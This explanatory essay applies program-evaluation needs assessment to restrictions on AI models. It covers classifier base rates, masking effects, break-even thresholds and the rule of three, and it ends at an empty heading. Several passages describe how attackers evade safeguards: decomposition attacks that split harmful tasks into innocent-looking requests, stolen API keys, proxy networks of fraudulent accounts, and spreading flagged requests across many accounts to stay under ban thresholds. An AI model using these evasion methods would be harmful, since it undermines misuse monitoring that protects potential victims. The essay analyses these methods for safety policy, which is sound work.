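# Needs assessment before restricting AI models: when does evidence of misuse justify a restriction?

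## What a needs assessment is and what AI restrictions are

A needs assessment is the step of program evaluation in which evaluators ask whether a problem exists, whom it affects, how widespread it is, and what response it needs. Evaluators developed it for social programs. For example, before a city pays for shelters, someone should find out how many people lack a bed. AI developers and governments face a similar decision when they consider a capability restriction, which is any measure that stops some or all users from getting a certain kind of help from an AI model. The restriction is aimed at attackers, who intend harm and use the model towards it, or would if they could. It also does harm, much of it to legitimate users, meaning everyone else, including the chemists and security testers whose work resembles an attacker's.

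Whether enough attackers exist to justify a restriction is partly a factual question, and social scientists have worked on questions of that kind for about fifty years.

### Five kinds of assessment

In *An Overview of Program Evaluation*, the opening chapter of their textbook, Rossi, Lipsey and Freeman (2004) define program evaluation as the use of social research methods to investigate how effective social programs are, in ways that fit the politics around a program and help people decide what to do. They divide evaluation into five domains, and the right-hand column below applies each one to an AI restriction.

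| Kind of assessment | Question about a social program | Same question about an AI restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Does the problem exist, in whom, and how widely? | Do attackers seek this help from AI models, and how many of them? |
| Program theory | Would these services plausibly produce the result? | Would attackers who lose the help fail, or find it elsewhere? |
| Implementation | Do the services reach the intended people? | Does the safeguard block the requests it targets? |
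| Impact | Did the program change the outcome? | Did less harm occur than would have occurred without it? |
| Efficiency | Was the result worth the cost? | Was the harm prevented worth the help that legitimate users lost? |

Each domain builds on the one before it, as Mississippi State University Extension explains in a guide to the scheme. A program theory is an account of how a service acts on a problem, so nobody can check it without knowing the problem. Impact is a change in the problem's size, so measuring it requires knowing the starting size. Need also limits efficiency, because a restriction on a model cannot prevent more harm than attackers would do with that model's help.

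A program may not help even when the need for it is real. The chapter reprints a 1993 letter in which Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan asked the Clinton administration what evidence it had for a $930 million "family preservation" program. Moynihan did not doubt the need, having watched families break up for three decades. But evaluators in Illinois had just tested a program of this type in a randomized experiment with about 1,600 families and found that it did nothing to keep children from being placed outside the home. A needs assessment can give a reason to drop a program, but evaluators need the other four domains as well to justify one.

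### The steps

Brouselle (2026), in *Defining what is, what should be and for whom*, quotes two complementary definitions. In the first, from the 2019 edition of the Rossi textbook, evaluators determine whether a program is needed and, if so, the nature and extent of the need and what services would meet it. The second defines a need as a measured gap between the present state of affairs and the desired one. Brouselle adds that evaluators can assess needs before a program starts or while it runs, since a need may shrink or change after the program begins. This matters for AI restrictions because many are already in force.

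In the textbook's procedure, evaluators first define the problem precisely, together with the people it affects and the people who would pay for a response. "AI misuse" might mean any question on a forbidden topic, or only a completed crime in which a model's answer made a difference. Those two definitions will give very different counts of misuse.

Evaluators next estimate the problem's extent. Rossi, Lipsey and Freeman use child abuse as their example. A few cases are enough to show that abuse exists, but it is much harder to determine how many children suffer it, and where. Abuse happens in private and many cases go unreported, so evaluators have to combine several sources, each with its own gaps. Similarly, someone who has read one alarming conversation between a user and a chatbot knows that the problem exists but knows almost nothing about its extent.

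Evaluators then identify the target population, separating the people at risk of the problem from those who have it and from those who would take up the program. Finally, they describe what that population needs, which can show that the plan should change. IDinsight's *Needs assessment*, a guide from a research organization that advises development programs, gives the example of a charity that plans to hand out free menstrual products so that girls will attend school more. The girls already have the products but stay home because the school bathrooms have no bins, so the charity should buy bins instead.

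IDinsight also advises writing down a threshold before collecting the data. If a program relies on mobile phones, its planners should decide in advance whether it can work when 75 percent, or 50 percent, of the target population has one. The same advice applies to AI restrictions, because a developer that has not decided how much misuse would justify a restriction can read almost any count as support for what it already wanted to do.

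### Rossi's count of the homeless in Chicago

Peter Rossi, the sociologist who was the textbook's lead author, took on a measurement of this kind in the 1980s, when nobody had good figures on homelessness in the United States. The Census Bureau counted people by listing dwellings, so it missed anyone without one. An essay in The New York Review of Books describes the estimates people used instead. The activist Mitch Snyder put the national figure at two to three million, and journalists repeated it. When the television host Ted Koppel asked where his numbers came from, Snyder answered that everybody had demanded a number, so he and his colleagues had made a lot of phone calls. "They have no meaning, no value," he said. In 1984 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) surveyed local informants by telephone and estimated 250,000 to 350,000, which was more systematic but still largely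 a sum of guesses.

In Chicago, advocates claimed that 15,000 to 25,000 people were homeless on an average night. Rossi set out to count them in September 1985. He defined the homeless as everyone sleeping in a free shelter or in a public place such as a doorway, a park or a bus station. People in shelters were easy to count. For the streets, he drew a random sample of city blocks and sent out interviewers in the early hours of the morning, in pairs and with off-duty policemen. They searched every space they could reach without meeting a locked door or a security guard, and asked everyone they found, awake or asleep, whether they had a home. Rossi paid the respondents, and almost all of them answered. Nine out of ten said they had a home, so counting everyone out at that hour as homeless would have inflated the street figure tenfold.

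Scaling up from the sampled blocks, Rossi estimated that about 1,400 homeless adults were on the streets and in public buildings. Another 1,400 adults and children were in shelters, for a total of about 2,800. He repeated the survey in the winter of 1986, when the cold had moved people indoors, and got about 2,500 according to The New York Review of Books, or about 2,300 according to Reason's *Brief Review* of his book on the study. Both surveys' totals were just under 0.1 percent of the city's almost three million residents. The advocates' figure was between five and nine times as high as the September count.

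The advocates reacted badly. The reviewer for Reason, a libertarian magazine, describes Rossi as a brave man whom the homeless lobby "thoroughly mugged", and in 1987 Rossi published an essay titled *No good applied social research goes unpunished*. The arguments against low counts of this kind, in Chicago and elsewhere, are still worth considering, though some are much stronger than others.

One is that the homeless hide. Some sleep in basements whose owners let them stay in return for daytime work, others in abandoned buildings with makeshift locks on the doors, and Rossi's interviewers stopped at locked doors. When the Census Bureau tried a street count in Chicago a few years later, researchers sent 60 observers to watch. *Counting Chicago's Homeless* (1992) reports that they saw census staff at only a third of the sites they watched, and that their own estimates of the homeless there were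 substantially higher than the official ones. That was a different count with different staff, but it shows that street counts can go wrong. Still, hiding cannot plausibly explain the whole gap in Rossi's count. Shelter residents are easy to count, so for the true number to be even 15,000, he would have had to miss about nine of every ten people outside the shelters.

The length of time covered makes a bigger difference. According to The Village Voice's *Body Count*, Snyder's national figure was meant to cover everyone without shelter over a year, whereas HUD and Rossi estimated a single night. Epidemiologists call the share of a population with a condition at one time its prevalence, and the number of new cases in a period its incidence. For homelessness, the two differ greatly. The New York Review of Books describes a 1990 telephone survey by Bruce Link and colleagues at Columbia University,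 in which 3 percent of adults said they had been in a shelter or on the streets in the previous five years. Allowing for people without telephones, that is six or seven million people, with at least 100,000 becoming homeless every month. The essay's guess for a single night in the same period is 300,000 to 400,000. Half of those who became homeless were off the streets within a couple of months, yet the long-term homeless made up about half of those homeless on any given night. A city that plans from the nightly count will therefore plan for a different population, with different needs, than one that plans from the yearly count.

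Chicago is also still arguing over how to define homelessness. HUD counts people in shelters, on the street and in places unfit for habitation. The Chicago Coalition to End Homelessness, an advocacy group, wants to include anyone without regular, adequate housing and says the narrower definition costs the city funding, as Axios' *Chicago homelessness fell — but the real count is much higher* (2026) reports. For 2024, HUD's figure was 18,836 and the Coalition's was 58,625, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *New report finds Chicago’s homeless population far higher than official count*. The larger number covers the whole year and includes people who are "doubling up" with relatives. Researchers used different definitions in Rossi's day too. A Minneapolis study that began in the same autumn of 1985, summarized in the Institute for Research on Poverty's *Tracking the homeless*, classed people as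 homeless if they had been staying rent-free with a friend for less than a week and knew that it was temporary. Rossi's survey would have missed them by design. Both definitions are reasonable, but they suit different programs, since a person sleeping in a doorway may need a shelter bed tonight, while a family on a cousin's floor probably needs help with rent rather than a shelter bed.

Rossi also did the last step and asked what sort of people these were. Of the 722 people in the Chicago sample, 23 percent had ever been in a psychiatric hospital, although many observers assumed that most of the homeless had been discharged from state mental hospitals. Nearly 39 percent had done some work in the previous month. A third said that they could not work because of mental illness or "nervous problems", so psychiatric care was a large part of the need, but a program designed for former mental patients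 would have misjudged most of the people it was for.

### How a need can be misconceived

In their textbook, Rossi, Lipsey and Freeman warn that starting a program without assessing the need may waste a lot of money, because the need may not exist or may be misunderstood. IDinsight lists three findings that should lead planners to redesign or end a program, and each has a counterpart in AI restrictions.

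- **The problem does not exist.** IDinsight's example is an HIV awareness campaign in a place where people already know about HIV and few have it. The AI counterpart is a developer that blocks questions about a method of attack that no attacker is asking about or would ask about.
- **The program misses the cause.** Paying girls to attend school achieves little if there is no school within walking distance. In the same way, a developer might block written instructions for a weapon when what stops attackers is a lack of materials and laboratory skill.
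- **Others already meet the need.** A charity plans to sell livestock vaccines to farmers who can get them free from the government. A developer might likewise block help with buying a dangerous substance that every supplier already refuses to sell to strangers.

A real need can also exist in a different population from the one the program reaches. For example, a developer might restrict its public chatbot while the attackers are using another developer's model.

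A program that addresses an absent need will also look like a success, as the campaign against HIV would in a place without HIV. Suppose that attackers make *D* attempts a month to get some kind of help before a restriction, and *M* attempts succeed each month after it. If every attempt used to succeed and nothing else changes, the restriction prevents *D* − *M* successes a month. A developer that never measured *D* and now observes *M* = 0 may conclude that the restriction works perfectly, but *M* would also be 0 if *D* had been 0 all along.

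A developer can also make the opposite mistake, by measuring *D* before a model is good enough to help attackers, finding nothing, and concluding that nobody wants the help. A simple count of present cases will miss latent demand, which is misuse that would occur if the capability were available, but that nobody observes because the capability is absent, blocked or unknown to attackers.

### The main kinds of restriction

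Developers restrict what their models will do in several ways, often at once. Each method takes help away from a different group of people, so the differences matter for a needs assessment.

The most common restriction is **trained refusal**. During training, the developer shows the model examples of declining harmful requests, or rewards it for declining them. The tendency to refuse is then stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and applies to everyone who uses the model. The model usually has little information about who is asking, so a toxicologist and a poisoner who ask the same question tend to get the same answer. Attackers can sometimes get around the refusal by rewording the request. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer's supervision, they can also retrain it until it stops refusing.

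A **safety classifier** is a smaller automated system that runs alongside the main model, screens requests or answers, and blocks or reroutes those it flags as risky. It typically gives each text a risk score and steps in when the score reaches a threshold the developer chooses. A lower threshold catches more attackers but also produces more false positives, which are harmless requests that the classifier blocks or reroutes. Developers can adjust a classifier without retraining the main model, but they can enforce it only on computers they control.

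Some developers follow the classifier with **fallback to a weaker model**. When a request triggers the classifier, a less capable model answers it instead of the user getting a refusal. This is milder for legitimate users, but it also limits what the restriction can achieve, because an attacker loses only the difference between the strong model's help and the weak one's. To show a need for the fallback, a developer would have to show that this difference matters.

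**Trusted access** screens users rather than individual requests. The developer withholds a capability from the public and grants it to people or organizations it has vetted, such as a security company that wants to test its own software. Students and independent researchers may be just as harmless as people with an employer and a professional record, but they have a harder time proving it.

The bluntest measure is **delayed or withheld release**, in which the developer keeps the whole model from the public for months or permanently. Nobody outside the company can then use it, even for purposes unrelated to the feared harm. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can release it, watch what people do with it, and tighten the safeguards later. But nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so its developer has to decide whether to withhold it before anyone has had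 a chance to misuse it.

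## Users, attackers and victims are different populations

These restrictions apply to people who use a model, but many of the people they protect may never have used one. The standard terms of needs assessment tend to obscure this difference, because evaluators developed them for programs that serve the people who have the problem.

The Rossi textbook distinguishes three groups. The **population at risk** is everyone with a significant chance of developing the problem, such as women of child-bearing age for a birth control program. The **population in need** already has the problem, such as people with HIV for a program that supplies HIV drugs. The **population in demand** is the part of the population in need that wants what the program offers. It is usually smaller, since some people with HIV will not take the drugs. This scheme fits a housing program well because the same person needs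 a home, wants the apartment and receives it.

A restriction on an AI model affects three different groups. Potential victims need protection. Attackers are the people the restriction has to stop, and they will try to get around it. Legitimate users bear most of the burden. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it, used Anthropic's model Claude in a series of break-ins. At one airline, they reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. The passengers needed protection whether or not they had ever used Claude. If Anthropic had blocked such requests more strictly, the burden would have fallen on legitimate users such as security testers.

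Restrictions on cold medicine also involve three different populations. Pseudoephedrine relieves a blocked nose, but it is also an ingredient of methamphetamine, so from 2004 American states and the federal government limited its sale. The limits were meant to protect communities with drug labs by stopping the people who cooked the drug, but they also made the medicine harder to buy for people with colds. According to *Drug Control* (2013), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), lab incidents fell through 2007 and then rose again. They rose partly because of a new technique for making small batches, and partly because of "smurfing", in which cooks recruited groups of people who each bought the legal amount at several stores. Housing authorities rarely have to plan for clients who organize to get around their rules. Oregon and Mississippi also required a prescription, and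 lab incidents there fell, but GAO lacked the data to determine the overall effect on ordinary buyers.

An assessment of an AI restriction therefore needs separate estimates of how many people attackers might harm and how badly, how many attackers seek the help in a given period (the misuse demand), and how many legitimate users send requests that resemble an attacker's. None of these estimates can replace another. For example, a few attackers can harm millions of people, as at the airline, and a thousand may harm nobody if they all fail.

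### Four kinds of need

People also mean different things by "need". *A taxonomy of social need* (Bradshaw, 1972) separated four definitions that administrators and researchers were using, and applied them to a local authority's planning of homes for the elderly. The right-hand column below applies them to the need for protection from AI misuse.

| Kind of need | Housing for the elderly | Protection from AI misuse |
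|---|---|---|
| Normative: conditions fall short of an expert standard | Old people in overcrowded homes, or homes without basic amenities | People whom experts judge to be in danger from a model's help to attackers |
| Felt: people want the service | Old people who tell a survey that they would like to move | People who tell a survey that they want protection from AI-assisted fraud |
| Expressed: people ask for the service | Old people on the waiting list | Victims who report a crime or complain to a developer |
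| Comparative: similar people already receive the service | Old people who resemble the existing tenants | People exposed to a model as capable as one that already has the restriction |

Bradshaw called the housing waiting list "the easiest measure of need to obtain and the most inadequate". Some people on it have since found a home, while the authority's rules keep others off it. A developer's nearest equivalent is its log of blocked requests, which similarly includes curious people with no harmful plan and leaves out attackers who went elsewhere. A further defect is that attackers in the log are asking for what the restriction withholds, whereas people on a housing list are asking for the service itself. At best the log measures demand for misuse, and someone still has to work out what that demand means for potential victims.

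Victims' own requests for protection are also hard to use, because a person who loses money to a convincing email usually cannot tell whether a model wrote it. Some dangers may have hardly any victims to ask. Bradshaw gave the example of fluoride in the water supply, a need that public health specialists recognized long before the public felt or demanded it. Restrictions on help with biological weapons rest largely on this kind of normative need. Bradshaw warned that experts may disagree, and that an expert who declares a need is making a value judgment, which listeners often mistake for a fact. The experts may still be right, but a developer that relies on them should state whose standard it is using.

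Comparative need is the weakest of the four as an argument for a restriction. Bradshaw pointed out that when one area has fewer services than another, the better-served area may still have too few. With restrictions, the developer that has more of them may also have too many. A developer that copies another's block learns nothing about whether the original was necessary. Bradshaw also had a category for services that people keep receiving although experts see no need for them and nobody wants or asks for them. His example was old charities that bought farthing candles for old ladies at Michaelmas when the money could have paid electricity bills. A block could likewise remain in place after the instructions it covers have become easy to find elsewhere.

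### Why a model's users are a poor sample of attackers

Rossi could draw a random sample of places to search in Chicago because the city's blocks were known. Nobody has a list of attackers, so a developer that wants to count them has to start with those who use its service. Evaluators call this problem self-selection. In *Basic concepts for the design of evaluation during programme implementation*, Habicht, Mason and Tabatabai give the example of a program to prevent low birthweight. Mothers who join may be richer, better educated and more motivated than those who don't, and this could explain much of the difference in birthweight between the two groups. Attackers who use a commercial model may likewise differ from attackers in general.

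Some attackers run open-weight models, so no developer can see their prompts. Others use no AI, perhaps because their existing tools work well enough. Neither group appears in a developer's logs, but both count towards an estimate of how many people are trying to do a certain kind of harm.

Another group uses commercial models under someone else's name. An API key is a code, like a password, that a company's software uses to access a model and that the developer uses to bill the company. The ShinyHunters affiliates stole such keys during their break-ins, and Anthropic reports that they used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Until someone notices the theft, the developer's records will list the attacker's requests under the victim's name.

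Resold access makes even the number of users uncertain. Anthropic does not sell commercial access to Claude in China. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, AI labs get around this through proxy services, which resell access through large networks of fraudulent accounts. The labs want to train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, so a count of accounts would make it look like that many separate users. It also mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers to make detection harder. When Anthropic bans an account, a new one replaces it.

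Some attackers do use their own accounts but hide their intent. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. A developer that reads requests one by one would count this user as legitimate.

Ban counts can also overstate the number of attackers. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but it also bans accounts for breaking its commercial terms or its rules on supported regions. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in that period, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, about 11 percent of the number appealed. Bans that nobody appealed are harder to interpret, because the figures don't distinguish a harmless user who did not bother to appeal from an attacker who opened another account.

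Published cases are a still narrower sample. Anthropic states that the cases in its 2026 report are the most notable and novel it found, not typical misuse. A reader who judges attackers by them therefore sees only people whom Anthropic detected and then thought worth writing about. More data of the same kind would not correct this bias, even though the random error in a count is tiny with hundreds of millions of users.

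### Latent demand and the masking effect of safeguards

The hardest attackers to count are those who have not started yet. Someone with a grudge and no technical skill might try to break into a computer system only when a model can do most of the work. This is one form of latent demand. The attackers in Anthropic's 2026 report included a hacktivist and some financially motivated individuals who each ran campaigns against several victims. In Anthropic's judgment, such campaigns would have taken many skilled operators a year earlier. If that is right, a 2025 count of people able to run them would have missed most of these attackers.

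Bradshaw noticed the same thing in social services. In 1972 he described needs that experts accept and people feel, but for which there is no demand, possibly because there is no supply. One of his examples was free nursery education, since parents cannot apply to a nursery that does not exist. He also described people who qualify for an existing service but have not applied because of stigma, distance, charges, paperwork or not knowing about it. He called them "the iceberg below the waterline". Attackers can hold back for similar reasons. They may not know what a model can do, or they may expect a refusal or fear that the developer will report them.

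A working safeguard also reduces the misuse that a developer can see, which is called its **masking effect**. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 attackers a month would seek a certain kind of help from an unguarded model. With the safeguard in place, 700 of them use another model, 250 give up without trying, and 50 try and fail. The developer sees only 50 blocked attackers and no successful misuse. If it removes the safeguard because the problem looks small, up to 1,000 attackers a month may get the help. Low misuse behind a working safeguard is therefore poor evidence that the safeguard is unnecessary. It also matters how many attackers give up and how many switch models, because the safeguard may have prevented little harm by the 700 who switched. The developer cannot learn this from its logs, although studies of criminal forums provide some evidence that safeguards deter attackers.

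Anthropic's 2026 report seems to contain a real instance of this. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber tasks. All of the cyber cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Lack of interest is the least likely explanation, because attackers were using those other models for this kind of work during the same months. They probably stayed with models that would help them, though Anthropic may also have missed some of what they did.

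A developer can use latent demand to justify any restriction, since by definition nobody has observed it. Anyone who claims it exists should therefore provide other evidence, such as signs that attackers are seeking the same help from less guarded models or that people have attempted the same harm by older methods. For minor harms, a developer could also relax the safeguard for a small random sample of users and compare the results, but this would be reckless for a harm as serious as a biological weapon.

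### Why most flagged users are harmless

A developer that is sure attackers exist still has to tell them apart from everyone else. Three measures describe how well a safeguard does this. **Sensitivity** is the share of attackers it flags, **specificity** is the share of everyone else it leaves alone, and **positive predictive value** is the share of flagged people who are attackers. The World Bank's *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* uses similar measures for welfare programs, and describes a good program as one that covers most of the intended population and has high specificity and a high positive predictive value. Because attackers are so rare, a safeguard against misuse can have high sensitivity and specificity but a low positive predictive value.

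Suppose a model has 1 billion users, of whom 10,000 are attackers. Its safety classifier flags 99 percent of attackers (its sensitivity) and 0.1 percent of other users (a specificity of 99.9 percent).

| | Attackers | Other users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,900 | 999,990 | 1,009,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 998,990,010 | 998,990,110 |
| Total | 10,000 | 999,990,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

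About 1 percent of the flagged users are attackers. In general, if *N* users include *A* attackers, and the classifier flags a share *s* of attackers and a share *f* of everyone else, the proportion of flagged users who are attackers (the positive predictive value) is *sA* / (*sA* + *f*(*N* − *A*)). Raising *s* to 100 percent barely changes this value. Halving *f* nearly doubles it, to 1.9 percent. For half of the flagged users to be attackers, the classifier could flag no more than about one harmless user in 100,000. The original classifier would also reach about half if there were 1 million attackers instead of 10,000.

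Security agencies faced this problem long before AI developers did. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) imagines giving two groups of 10,000 people a lie detector test that is more accurate than real polygraphs are likely to be. In a group of criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 83 and 98 percent of those who fail are guilty, depending on the threshold used. In a group of security staff that includes 10 spies, only 0.5 to 5 percent of those who fail are spies. The Council found that the base rate, meaning the share of guilty people in the group, affects the number of false accusations per spy caught far more than the test's accuracy or threshold does. It also noted that screening might deter spies even if it identifies few of them, so the number caught cannot alone show whether the test is worthwhile.

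The classifier in the example is probably better than most real ones. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that reads a model's internal activity and catches 93.1 percent of harmful segments of an AI agent's work when set to flag at most 5 percent of harmless sessions. Those are not rates per user, but if they were, the detector could flag about 50 million harmless users in the example, and about one in 5,400 flagged users would be an attacker. A detector can also flag a larger share of harmless prompts after launch than in testing. In *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026), one detector set to flag 5 percent of a curated set of harmless prompts flagged between 12 and 27 percent of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model.

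For the same reason, the number of flags is almost useless as a measure of need. If the example had no attackers, the classifier would still flag 1 million people, only about 1 percent fewer than before. A developer could subtract the expected false positives to estimate the number of attackers, but only if it knew the false-positive rate very precisely. If the true rate might be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.11 percent, the number of false positives could vary by 200,000, 20 times the number of attackers.

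A classifier with a positive predictive value of 1 percent can still be useful. Screening raises the share of attackers from one in 100,000 among all users to about one in 100 among flagged users. Whether that is good enough depends on what the developer does next and how much harm the 9,900 attackers would have done. Delaying a million harmless people by a few seconds may be acceptable, but banning them all would not be.

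### Watching accounts over time

Safety classifiers usually score individual requests, and adding up the scores over an account's history changes the results a great deal. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand. A legitimate user who sends 1,000 requests a month has a 63 percent chance of at least one flag, so a developer that restricted accounts after a single flag would soon restrict most of its regular users. If the developer waited for ten flags in a month instead, and the classifier's mistakes were independent, fewer than one such user in a million would reach ten by chance. An attacker who sent 100 harmful requests would almost certainly reach ten, even if the classifier caught only half of them.

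The classifier's mistakes are not independent, however. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to try to break into their systems, set it off for the same reason every working day. Suppose the billion users include 100,000 people whose ordinary work gets them more than ten flags a month. They outnumber the 10,000 attackers ten to one, so about one restricted account in eleven belongs to an attacker. That is far better than one in a hundred, but the errors now fall on the same people every month, many of whom do defensive work that the potential victims depend on.

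OpenAI describes a system of this kind in its help pages for some GPT-5.6 models. If an account sends many risky-looking requests about cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI may temporarily run extra checks on every request from that account, including those about other subjects. A notice about these checks does not mean that OpenAI has found a violation. Security professionals and some biologists can apply for trusted access. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, when automated systems flag a possible threat of violence, the company then reviews the context because those systems may miss a user's intent.

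An account's history can also expose a decomposition attack, in which an attacker splits a task into innocent-looking pieces. Pramod and colleagues tested this on a benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts of conversations with AI agents. Monitors that judged what the agent was doing gave a decomposition attack a higher risk score than a harmless conversation about 95 percent of the time. Developers can also look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes combining classifiers with tools that summarize large volumes of conversations.

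If a developer waits for a pattern of misuse before acting, the attacker gets some answers first. This matters little for a fraud campaign that needs thousands of messages, but a great deal if a single answer could supply a missing step in making a weapon. Attackers can also spread their requests over several accounts, much as methamphetamine cooks spread their purchases over many buyers. Electronic tracking let stores refuse anyone who had reached the legal limit, yet GAO found that it had not reduced lab incidents. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for companies that build products on its models, warns that blocking a user works only if the user cannot easily open a new account. If a developer blocks accounts that reach ten flags in a month, someone who controls 20,000 accounts could send nine flagged requests from each, or 180,000 a month, without losing an account.

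## How much misuse would justify a restriction

A developer cannot decide whether to restrict its model from the number of attackers alone, even if the count is accurate. A thousand attackers might be far too few to justify blocking harmless requests, or far too many to tolerate, depending on what they can do with the model's help. IDinsight advises setting a threshold before collecting data, which applies here too. US regulators have a method for finding a threshold when they cannot predict how many attacks to expect.

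Analysts can use break-even analysis to calculate how large a rule's benefit would have to be to cover its cost, without estimating the actual benefit. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) describes how the Department of Homeland Security did this for a proposed security program on ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that bombers also use. Because terrorist attacks in the United States are too rare and varied to forecast, the department used the losses from the Oklahoma City bombing to calculate how often similar attacks would have to happen for the program to pay for itself. Supporters and critics could then debate whether attacks were likely to be that frequent.

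The method can also count against a security measure. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* applies it to the increase in US domestic security spending in the decade after September 2001. To be worth its cost, the extra spending would have to stop 1,667 otherwise successful attacks of a specified size every year. That number is high enough to doubt that the spending was justified, even without a precise forecast of terrorism.

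### The yearly benefit

The calculation for an AI restriction can start with *A*, the number of attackers who would attempt a certain kind of harm in a year, including latent demand. Only a share *p* of them would use the model in question.

Many attackers who use the model would have succeeded without it, so the relevant measure is the **uplift**, *u*, the increase in an attacker's chance of success over the next best tool. If 3 percent of fraudsters succeed with existing tools and 8 percent succeed with the model, *u* is 0.05. The model's **marginal risk**, the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools, is *A* × *p* × *u* × *H*, where *H* is the harm per success.

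A restriction removes only a share *r* of this added harm, because some attackers get around the safeguard and others move to another model or method (**displacement**). In the earlier example of 1,000 attackers, 700 switched to another model. If that model was just as good, *r* was 0.3, even though nobody succeeded on the restricted one. An analyst must count each substitute only once, putting a search engine in *u*, as part of the next best tool, and an equally capable rival model in *r*.

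The yearly benefit is then:

*A* × *p* × *u* × *r* × *H*

The value of *r* also changes over time and differs between attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a developer that withholds a model while others look for substitutes. In the baseline, sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies take about 1.05 years on average to find one, by stealing or copying the model or using a foreign equivalent. At that rate, 39 percent would still lack a substitute after one year and 15 percent after two. Opportunistic attackers mostly don't look for substitutes, so a restriction may continue to stop nearly all of them. These rates are assumptions, but the pattern is plausible, so an *r* measured just after a restriction starts will probably be too high for the most capable attackers later on.

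### The cost and the break-even point

The yearly cost of a restriction is *N* × *f* × *c* + *F*, where *N* is the number of legitimate requests a year in the restricted subject, *f* is the safeguard's false positive rate, and *c* is the average cost to the user of each false positive. *F* is the fixed costs, such as building a classifier and paying reviewers.

The restriction breaks even when benefit equals cost. Solving for the number of attackers gives:

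*A* = (*N* × *f* × *c* + *F*) / (*p* × *u* × *r* × *H*)

The table applies this to two restrictions, using invented numbers. Both apply to 100 million legitimate requests a year and have a false positive rate of 2 percent, a cost of $1 per false positive and fixed costs of $8 million, so each costs $10 million a year.

| | Fraud | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attackers who would use the model (*p*) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
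| Uplift in their chance of success (*u*) | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Share of added harm that the restriction stops (*r*) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harm per success (*H*) | $10,000 | $100 billion |
| Yearly benefit per attacker | $50 | $10 million |
| **Break-even number of attackers** | **200,000** | **1** |

In the fraud case, 40,000 of the 200,000 attackers would use the model, and using it would lead to 2,000 extra successful frauds. The restriction would prevent 1,000 of these, saving $10 million. A good study of the number of attackers can decide whether the restriction is justified, because the restriction would cost about ten times what it saved if there were 20,000 attackers but would save ten times its cost if there were 2 million.

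In the catastrophe case, one attacker a year is enough to justify a restriction. The chance that this person uses the model, succeeds because of it, and would have been stopped by the restriction is one in 10,000. With a harm of $100 billion, the restriction therefore prevents an expected loss of $10 million a year. *Breaking Bad?* (Farber 2014) gives $9 million as the value that US regulators then placed on a statistical life, so $100 billion corresponds to about 11,000 deaths. The restriction is worthwhile whether there are three such attackers or thirty, so the exact number hardly matters. The justification depends on *u*, *r* and *H*, and a developer cannot learn any of these by counting attackers.

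This result depends on the uplift being as high as one in a thousand. If a lack of materials and laboratory skill stops nearly everyone, the uplift might be one in ten million. The break-even number would then be 10,000 attackers, and demand would matter again. Debates about restrictions on catastrophic misuse should therefore focus mostly on uplift and how much of it a restriction can remove.

The cost estimate may be wrong as well. An average of $1 per mistake is reasonable if a blocked user loses a minute, but it leaves out rare, large losses, such as those from a security flaw that nobody fixes because the model refused to help find it. In Commey's baseline, defenders take longer than sophisticated adversaries to find a substitute, about 1.43 years on average, so withholding the model delays the defenders more. An analyst who counts the unlikely disasters a restriction might prevent should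 also count the ones it might cause.

### What finding no cases proves

Suppose a developer draws a random sample of 1 million users, examines each one's history, and finds no attackers. The number of attackers among all users could still be well above zero. If a share *q* of all users are attackers, the chance that a random sample of *n* users contains none is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when *q* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after *n* observations without a case, 3/*n* is a 95 percent upper bound on the rate, which statisticians call the **rule of three**.

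If a sample of 1 million users contains no attackers, the upper bound is three attackers per million users. A service with 1 billion users could therefore have up to 3,000 attackers.

This assumes that the reviewers recognize every attacker they look at. If they recognize only half, the bound doubles to 6,000, and if they recognize one in ten, it rises to 30,000. In general, if reviewers recognize a share *s* of attackers, the bound is 3/(*s* × *n*). The developer can rarely know *s*, since it would need to know about the attackers its reviewers missed. It could estimate *s* by having testers imitate attackers, though real attackers may hide better than testers.

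Even a loose bound can settle the fraud case. The rule puts an upper bound of 3,000 on the number of attackers who use this model, far below the break-even point of 40,000. The bound would stay below that point as long as the reviewers recognized at least one attacker in thirteen. A clean sample would be strong evidence against the restriction, provided that no safeguard was already discouraging fraudsters when the developer drew the sample.

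The same sample is nearly useless in the catastrophe case. If there is one attacker a year, with a one in five chance of using the model, then an attacker uses it about once every five years. Neither a larger sample nor a perfect check of all 1 billion users can rule that out, because the next attacker may not arrive until next year. The rule of three works for years as well as for users. The developer would therefore need 15 years of perfect checks without a case to bring the upper bound down to one attacker every five years, and models and attackers will have changed many times by then.

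### Published risk models

Several researchers have built models with terms like these, although each leaves some of them out.

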